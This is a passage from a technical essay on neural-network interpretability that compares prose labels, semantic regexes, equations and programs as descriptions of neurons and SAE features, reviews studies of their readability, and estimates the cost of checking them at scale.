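One V4 neuron, for example, responds to round, glossy, eye-like shapes with bright highlights, surrounded by skin or similar textures. The generated pictures included these shapes and activated the neuron strongly, but did not fully reflect that the background colour can vary. For V1, the model described oriented edges, the spacing of stripes and whether a shape is lighter or darker than its surroundings. The method passes a basic check here, because neuroscientists established these properties decades ago and the prompt contained no information about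 them.

To score the descriptions, the researchers counted the neurons for which the best generated image had a more extreme response than 95% or 99% of the photographs. As a baseline, they rotated, shifted and resized random photographs in the same way. The last column of the table is a calculation of how often at least one of 15 random photographs would pass without any such adjustment:

| Area and effect | Required response | Images from descriptions | Baseline | Best of 15 random photographs |
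|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% | 54% |
| V4, activation | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% | 14% |
| V4, suppression | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% | 54% |
| V4, suppression | Bottom 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 14% |
| V1, activation | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% | 54% |
| V1, activation | Top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% | 14% |
| V1, suppression | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% | 54% |
| V1, suppression | Bottom 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 14% |

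A random photograph has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, so the chance that at least one of 15 is in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The reported baseline of 8.8% is far too low to be the best of 15 photographs, but the score for the descriptions uses the best image. The gap between 96.1% and 8.8% therefore exaggerates what the descriptions contribute. The results for the top 1% are more convincing, because 84.4% is far above the 14% expected from the best of 15. Rotating and resizing the random photographs would raise that 14%, though it is hard to say by how much.

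### Where the words fell short

The descriptions do worst on suppression in V1, where at the 5% threshold they do about as well as 15 random photographs would. Lad and colleagues suggest two main explanations, which their experiments cannot separate. A V1 neuron may be quiet for many unrelated reasons, such as the wrong angle, spacing or position, and one paragraph may not cover them all. Language and image generators may also be too imprecise for features as fine as an exact angle.

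Another of their analyses suggests that English is only part of the problem. For each pair of neurons, they calculated how similar the neurons' activity was and how similar the texts about them were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. By chance, the correlation would rarely exceed about 0.03.

| Compared with the neurons' activity | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs, as represented by a vision model | 0.52 | 0.62 |
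| Captions of the photographs | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Short descriptions of the neurons | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Condensing the captions into a description barely lowered the correlation in V4 but cut it by more than half in V1. The captions evidently contained useful details about V1 neurons, and the language model left out many of them in its summary. A longer description, or one that includes numbers, might retain more.

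Step 5 tries rotations through the full 360° because the image generator cannot produce edges at a neuron's preferred angle on request. A description can therefore pass without giving the angle. The high activation scores in V1 show that words can capture the kind of pattern a neuron there responds to, but the test does not measure whether they capture the angle, which is the one quantity that the mouse equation describes.

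The test also does not cover the middle of the neuron's response range. A description passes if the images generated from it produce extreme responses, even if it would not help a reader predict which of two ordinary photographs the neuron would respond to more. The generated images must reach the same tail of the response distribution as the original 15, but they do not have to produce the same level of activity.

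The researchers did not show the generated images to the monkeys, so all the responses to these images are predictions from the digital twins. They kept only neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with the recorded averages, which was 84% of the neurons in V1 and 52% in V4. A correlation of 0.4 means that the twin accounts for just 16% of the variation. The models that wrote the captions, drew the images and predicted the responses had also learned from similar photographs, so their outputs may match each other better than they would match the responses of a monkey's brain.

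### When to use an equation and when to use words

The mouse equation depends on the angle of the grating, which the researchers could set and measure. This let them plot the responses, see the errors near the peak and fit an exponent. The equation gives a response at every angle, but it cannot describe a response to a photograph, because angle is only one of a photograph's many relevant properties.

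Researchers have no short list of variables against which to plot the responses of V4 neurons. A written description can combine properties such as "round, glossy and eye-like" without first defining a scale for each. Words are therefore the better starting point for these neurons, even though they leave out how the response changes between its extremes.

Researchers can still draw tuning curves for such cells by building an axis from images. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* did this for neurons along the pathway that recognises objects. It used a generative model to evolve images that activated each neuron, then measured responses along axes through the space of images. When the evolved images activated the neuron strongly, 52% of the axes that affected its response gave bell-shaped curves and 12% gave steady ramps. With evolved images that activated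 it less, 25% gave bells and 36% gave ramps. A bell looks like a ramp if all the images lie on one side of its peak, so the shape of the curve depends partly on where in the image space the researcher starts.

The choice of images can also mislead people who describe neurons in words. Binxu Wang, a Harvard researcher, warns in the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be misleading, because people tend to choose test images that make sense to them. Screening 1.2 million photographs reduces this risk, but people still chose what to photograph.

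Most features that researchers find in language models resemble V4 neurons. These features respond to topics, phrasings or kinds of context, and a researcher has no obvious number to calculate from the text. The exceptions are features that respond to numbers, dates, temperatures or positions in a line. A short program can often extract these values, which makes an equation or tuning curve practical. Nobody seems to have counted how many features are of this second kind. One bell-shaped equation might be enough for the ten character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a preferred count and a width for each feature, much as one equation describes the mouse cells.

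## Whether people can read and check these explanations, and at what cost

To measure readability, researchers have to give people explanations and see what they can do with them. The closest test comparing a formal notation with prose looked at features that respond to patterns in text.

### A notation for text patterns

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe SAE features in a small formal notation instead of English. The notation is named after regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The researchers looked through thousands of features and added an element to the notation whenever a recurring pattern required one.

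For example, one feature in GPT-2 is active on times of day followed by "p.m.". Its description in the notation is:

```
[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]
```

A *field* matches anything in a category, a *symbol* matches an exact string, and a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring". If two parts are side by side, the second must directly follow the first. A vertical bar means "or", a question mark makes a part optional, and a *context* limits a pattern to one subject. For example, `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".

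GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored the descriptions, for 100 features per layer in one SAE for GPT-2 and two for Gemma-2-2B. Boggust and colleagues compared the notation with two kinds of prose, one from OpenAI's prompt and one from the prompt of Paulo and colleagues. The three scores in this table are for GPT-2, and the lengths cover all three SAEs:

| | Prose, OpenAI's prompt | Prose, Paulo and colleagues' prompt | Semantic regex |
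|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity (do texts written from the description activate the feature?) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection (can a scorer use it to pick out activating texts?) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Faithfulness (does it match what the model writes under steering?) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Median length in characters | 55 | 139 | 41 |
| Identical description on repeat runs | 12.2% | 0% | 33.6% |

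The paper's conclusion that the notation performs on a par with prose is generous. In 18 comparisons (six scores on each of three SAEs), the notation's average was below that of the longer prose 17 times, and the researchers could show that it was at most 5% worse in only five. Most of the gaps are small. Some of the difference may come from the scorer, GPT-4o-mini, which handles English well but had only a short description of the notation in its prompt and sometimes misread an element. But using the larger GPT-4o for both jobs hardly changed the comparison.

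The figures for repeat runs mostly measure how easily a computer can recognise that two descriptions agree. The explainer received a different sample of activating texts each time, and a run counted as consistent only if it produced exactly the same description. Two sentences of 139 characters will almost never match word for word, even if they mean the same thing. Automatic matching is still useful when there are thousands of features. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma both respond to the word "Advertisement". Their prose labels differ, but the notation gives `[:symbol Advertisement:]` for both, so a simple search would find the duplicate.

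### What 24 readers did with the descriptions

Boggust and colleagues then recruited 24 AI experts from their organisation. They chose 12 GPT-2 features that both the notation and the longer prose described accurately. Each expert saw three features described in prose and three others in the notation. For each feature, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss.

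Readers of the notation did as well or better on 9 of the 12 features. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because only about six people saw each feature in each format. If the formats were equally good and each feature were a coin toss, the notation would win at least 9 of the 12 about 7% of the time. The authors say they wanted qualitative insight rather than a statistical estimate, and the individual cases are more informative than the count.

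Extra words in the prose misled some readers. The prose described the "p.m." feature as "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". One reader took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which every reader of the notation included. Another feature responds to the phrase "expected to", and its prose label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One reader therefore offered, as a near miss, a sentence that mentioned the phrase without anticipating anything, but it activated the feature strongly. The shorter prose from OpenAI's prompt might have prevented such mistakes, but the readers never saw it.

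Prose did substantially better on two features, one of which responds to days of the week within full sentences. Readers who saw `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led readers to write longer phrases with higher activations. Both descriptions were accurate, but the notation omitted the context in which the feature is most active.

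The notation also has no way to say how strongly a feature responds. The closest it could come to the weekday unit from the first section is

```
[:symbol Tuesday:]|[:symbol Wednesday:]|[:symbol Thursday:]
```

which is the same on-or-off description as "Tuesday to Thursday", with an R² of 0.73 if one reads it as 1 or 0. For a feature that counts characters, it has nothing to offer. Ordinary regular expressions can count, since `.{35,55}` matches any 35 to 55 characters, but semantic regexes keep only the question mark. Even with counting, the pattern would give the ends of the feature's range and miss the hill between them.

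### Predicting a model's output from its formula

People have also tried to predict a model's output from its formula, though in settings far from interpretability. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The regression used either two or eight properties of the apartment, and people saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The two-property and eight-property versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

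In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the formula would predict before they saw the answer. Those who could see the two-term formula came closest, while those who could see all eight terms did worse than even people who saw no formula and had to learn from ten examples.

Showing the formula's coefficients also unexpectedly made people less likely to correct a pricing error in three of the four experiments. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted readers from the odd apartment. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout, and there was none in the experiment where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. Someone checking a formula for a neuron might also benefit from guessing the activation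 first.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found no sign that explanations helped people predict a model's output. Participants could edit texts and see how a classifier's predictions and explanations changed, but they then predicted its output on new texts only slightly better than chance. This was true even for a linear model that adds up a weight for each word. Such a model can have thousands of weights, so the result is compatible with the success of the two-term formula.

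Following a calculation by hand is hard too. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's yes-or-no answer for one input and then for a slightly different input. The instructions for the two arithmetic models broke the calculation into single steps. These are the results for the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said that they had really tried:

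| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after a small change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network with three hidden units | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns, so people did no better than chance on the neural network after the small change. Some took more than 30 minutes to work through the network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations.

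Calculating an activation by hand from the helix formula for GPT-J is impractical, since it takes 900 multiplications even in the reduced space of 100 dimensions. But a reader can learn the helix's structure from the formula, for example that 17 and 27 share a position on three of the four circles. A fair test of readability would have readers predict which numbers the model is likely to confuse, with a computer doing the arithmetic.

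The form of an equation also matters, apart from its length. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, generated 1,000 random formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them online. Some questions asked for the output at given inputs or for the matching graph. Others asked how the formula behaves over a range, such as whether it stays bounded. From the answers of 334 people, the researchers fitted a score for readability, which multiplies the share of correct answers by the readers' confidence:

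score = 79.1 − 0.2 · symbols − 0.5 · operations − 3.4 · functions − 4.5 · nestings

Here "functions" is the number of powers, roots, sines and cosines, and "nestings" is the number of times one of these directly contains another. Adding 3 to cos(a) lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the square root of cos(a) lowers it by 8.6, because this adds a function and a nesting.

A sum of separate waves avoids nesting, but each new wave with its own height and period lowers the score by 6.8 points. One coordinate of the number helix, with a linear term and seven waves, would score about 30. This is an extrapolation, because the formula is longer than any in the survey, and the score accounts for only about half of the variation in the answers. The survey's formulas were also random, so readers could not rely on familiar shapes. A neuroscientist who knows the Gaussian already knows most of the mouse tuning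 equation, even though its power inside an exponential should make it hard to read.

### Reading rules, code and plots

Programs are longer than most formulas, but programmers already spend 30% to 70% of their working time reading code, according to estimates cited in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022). Most developers agree that code written by others is hard to understand, according to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021). That paper also lists 39 factors that can affect how well people do in code comprehension experiments.

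Measuring a program's complexity may not be an adequate substitute for experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) argues that such measures are too narrow, because they reduce the code, the reader and the task to a single number. For example, the five-line sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted would look simple by line count, even though it contains a huge matrix.

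*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) tested explanations made of if-then rules. Adding lines or defining new concepts slowed readers considerably, while repeating variables had much less effect. Readers also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept for the next. Extracted programs, however, are mostly written in the second way. For example, the bracket checker defines `shares`, uses it to define `verdict`, and uses that to define `scores`.

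A short English label may make an extracted program easier to understand. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) gave two groups the same four exercises in understanding and maintaining code. Labels naming the algorithms were added to one group's code, and they improved comprehension. For an extracted program, the comment "counts open brackets" might help a reader more than shortening the program further. But a wrong comment could mislead readers, as the extra words did in the study of semantic regexes.

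None of these studies showed people a tuning curve of a unit in a network, or a projection of its activations. The nearest evidence is the survey question that asked people to match a formula with its graph, but the published score combines those answers with the rest. The only encouraging evidence that language models can read plots comes from the search Harris describes, in which the model used plots of earlier fits to improve the mouse equation. This suggests that the model could detect where a curve did not fit the data, but the search did not measure how accurately it reads plots.

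The reader test for semantic regexes would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show people a label, a formula or a tuning curve for the same unit and ask which of two inputs activates it more. For the weekday unit, the inputs might be Monday and Tuesday. People who saw only the label "Wednesday" would have no basis for choosing, while those who saw the tuning curve could read off 0.62 for Tuesday and 0 for Monday. The test would miss this advantage if it asked only for one phrase that activates the unit and one that doesn't, because "Wednesday" and "Sunday" would be correct answers whichever format people saw. A projection would need different questions, such as which two days the network represents as most similar.

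### Checking a program without understanding it

A person who cannot follow a program can still check it by running it on new inputs and comparing the results with the network's activations. This is an advantage over prose, which a person or a language model must interpret before it can be scored. But a program can pass this check in several ways without being a good explanation.

The simplest is that it contains a table of answers. This program matches the weekday unit on all seven days, to two decimal places:

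```
def unit(d):
    return [0, 0.62, 1, 0.62, 0, 0, 0][d]
```

If the table covered only five days, testing it on the other two would show that it isn't a rule. Once it covers every possible value, no held-out input remains, so only a reader or a limit on length can distinguish it from a rule. The table is accurate, but it leaves out that the response follows a cosine and repeats every week.

Tests also provide little evidence about inputs unlike those tested. Suppose a program matches the network on 300 randomly chosen texts. If it were wrong on 1% of such texts, it would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, so the true error rate is probably below 1%. This reasoning applies only to texts of the same kind. If a character named Wednesday appears in one text out of 10,000, the test would almost certainly not show how the program handles it. Someone has to think of that case, which is easier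 if they know the program's assumptions.

A program may also compute the right answer from the wrong quantity. In T-Tech's documents, a line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens, or 4.5 characters per token. A program that multiplied the number of tokens by 4.5 would approximate the character count on most ordinary lines, so it could seem to explain a character-counting feature reasonably well. It would fail on a line of unusually long or short words. The programs that Lueckmann and colleagues found for their simulated zebrafish had the wrong connections, even though they predicted its activity well. To catch such errors, researchers have to test inputs on which the two quantities differ, or intervene on the network itself.

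Replacing part of the network with the program, as Hayes and colleagues did with attention heads, is a stronger test that also doesn't require anyone to read the program. It shows whether the rest of the network can work with the program's outputs, but not whether the program follows the same steps as the part it replaced.

### Paying people to check labels

To check a prose explanation, someone has to judge whether each input fits the label, which quickly becomes expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper way to do this for neurons in vision models.

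In earlier studies, people usually looked at the images that most activate a neuron and judged whether its label fit them. This doesn't test whether the label also fits images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all. If the top images all show tennis balls, both "tennis ball" and "round object" would fit. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all images. Having three people judge every image in their collection would cost about $600 for one label.

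Judging a random sample doesn't work well, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a random sample of 90 images will miss it 91% of the time. The researchers therefore use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess where the concept is. They sample more heavily from images where the guess and the neuron's activation suggest that the image will have a large effect on the correlation. Then they correct for the uneven sampling:

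weight of an image = (chance of picking it at random) / (chance of picking it with this method)

An image that the method is 20 times as likely to pick counts for a twentieth as much. This reduced the number of judgements needed by a factor of about 30.

The other difficulty is that people make mistakes. The raters, whom the researchers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong 13% of the time. With a rare concept, such errors can outnumber the correct sightings. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of images and two raters both say that they see it in one. The odds that it is there are

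(0.01 / 0.99) · (0.87 / 0.13)² ≈ 0.45

or a probability of only 31%. A majority vote would count the concept as present. Oikarinen and colleagues use the probability instead, and replace the 1% with SigLIP's estimate for the image in question. This cut the cost by another factor of five, so a check needs two raters for each of 90 images and costs $0.72. For 1,000 pairs of a neuron and a label, the total fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The expected error in the correlation is still about 12%, or 16% without SigLIP's estimates.

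Linear Explanations, the method that did best in this test, can describe a neuron with a small formula such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The researchers limited it to one concept for the crowdsourced study, and it still had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. Two methods in which a language model writes the description averaged 0.12. The test may favour Linear Explanations because both use SigLIP, but the method also came first without SigLIP's estimates, by a smaller margin. The researchers think it does well because it tries to fit the whole range of activations, while the other methods concentrate on the highest.

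In an automated test, formulas with several concepts did better than single concepts. People could check such a formula without reading it. They would mark where there are dogs and where there are cats, and a computer would do the arithmetic, although each additional concept needs its own judgements. The same method would suit continuous quantities. A program can extract character counts or dates without human raters. For a quantity such as how cold a scene feels, raters would have to give a number instead of a tick, which Oikarinen and colleagues did not test. Their raters were also not experts, so a precise technical description might do worse than a simple one for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

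### The cost for 65,536 features

An SAE with 65,536 features is a reasonable example for estimating costs, since one of the SAEs in the semantic regex study is about that size. The table multiplies published prices by that number. The agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4o to run experiments on images, and was one of the two language-model methods that averaged 0.12:

| Task | Price for one unit | Price for 65,536 units |
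|---|---|---|
| Write a prose label or semantic regex with GPT-4o-mini | about $0.0002 | about $13 |
| Describe a vision neuron with MAIA | $0.65 to $1.16 | $43,000 to $76,000 |
| Check one label with crowd workers | $0.72 | $47,000 |
| Search for an equation, at the price of the mouse study | $8.25 | $541,000 |

Checking a label costs about 3,500 times as much as writing one, and searching for an equation costs about 40,000 times as much as writing a label.

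The equation search for the mouse neurons also took 45 minutes. If every feature needed its own search, the searches would take about 49,000 machine hours, or three weeks with a hundred running in parallel. Spending five minutes on each equation would then take one person about 5,500 hours, or three years of full-time work.

The five minutes is an assumption, because nobody has measured how long it takes to read and check such an equation. The semantic regex survey was meant to take about ten minutes for six descriptions, including writing the phrases. At that rate, reading and checking the features would take 1,800 hours. At 30 minutes each, which is how long some people spent on a tiny neural network, it would take 33,000 hours. Cheaper tokens would lower the $541,000 cost but not these hours.

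More importantly, the calculation assumes that each feature needs its own equation. The $8.25 search produced a single equation, which Harris and colleagues fitted to many cells. Each cell has its own values for the preferred angle, the width and the sharpness of the peak, and an ordinary fitting program can find these at almost no cost. The number of searches therefore depends on the number of families of features, not the number of features. If the ten character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku shared an equation, the search would cost $8.25 instead of $82.50, and a reader would study one equation and ten pairs of numbers.

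To see how much this could matter, suppose that 5% of the 65,536 features respond to a measurable quantity and that they come in families of ten. Both figures are invented. There would be about 3,300 such features in 330 families, and the totals would be:

| | One equation per feature, all features | One equation per family, 5% of features |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 65,536 | 330 |
| Token cost | $541,000 | $2,700 |
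| Machine hours | 49,000 | 250 |
| Human hours, at five minutes per equation | 5,500 | 27 |

The second column leaves out the effort of finding the families and working out which quantity each one represents. Bhalla and colleagues have a method for finding the families, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that working out the quantities takes a lot of researchers' time. Researchers could save time at the start by using a program to extract numbers, dates and positions from a large sample of text, plotting every feature against each of them, and searching for equations only where the curve is smooth.

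When a family of features shares one equation, an error in the equation would affect every feature in the family. A computer can calculate R² for each feature on new inputs, and people can then look at the features that fit worst. They could also check a random sample of 300 of the rest, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. If they found no errors, the error rate among the rest would probably be below 1%.
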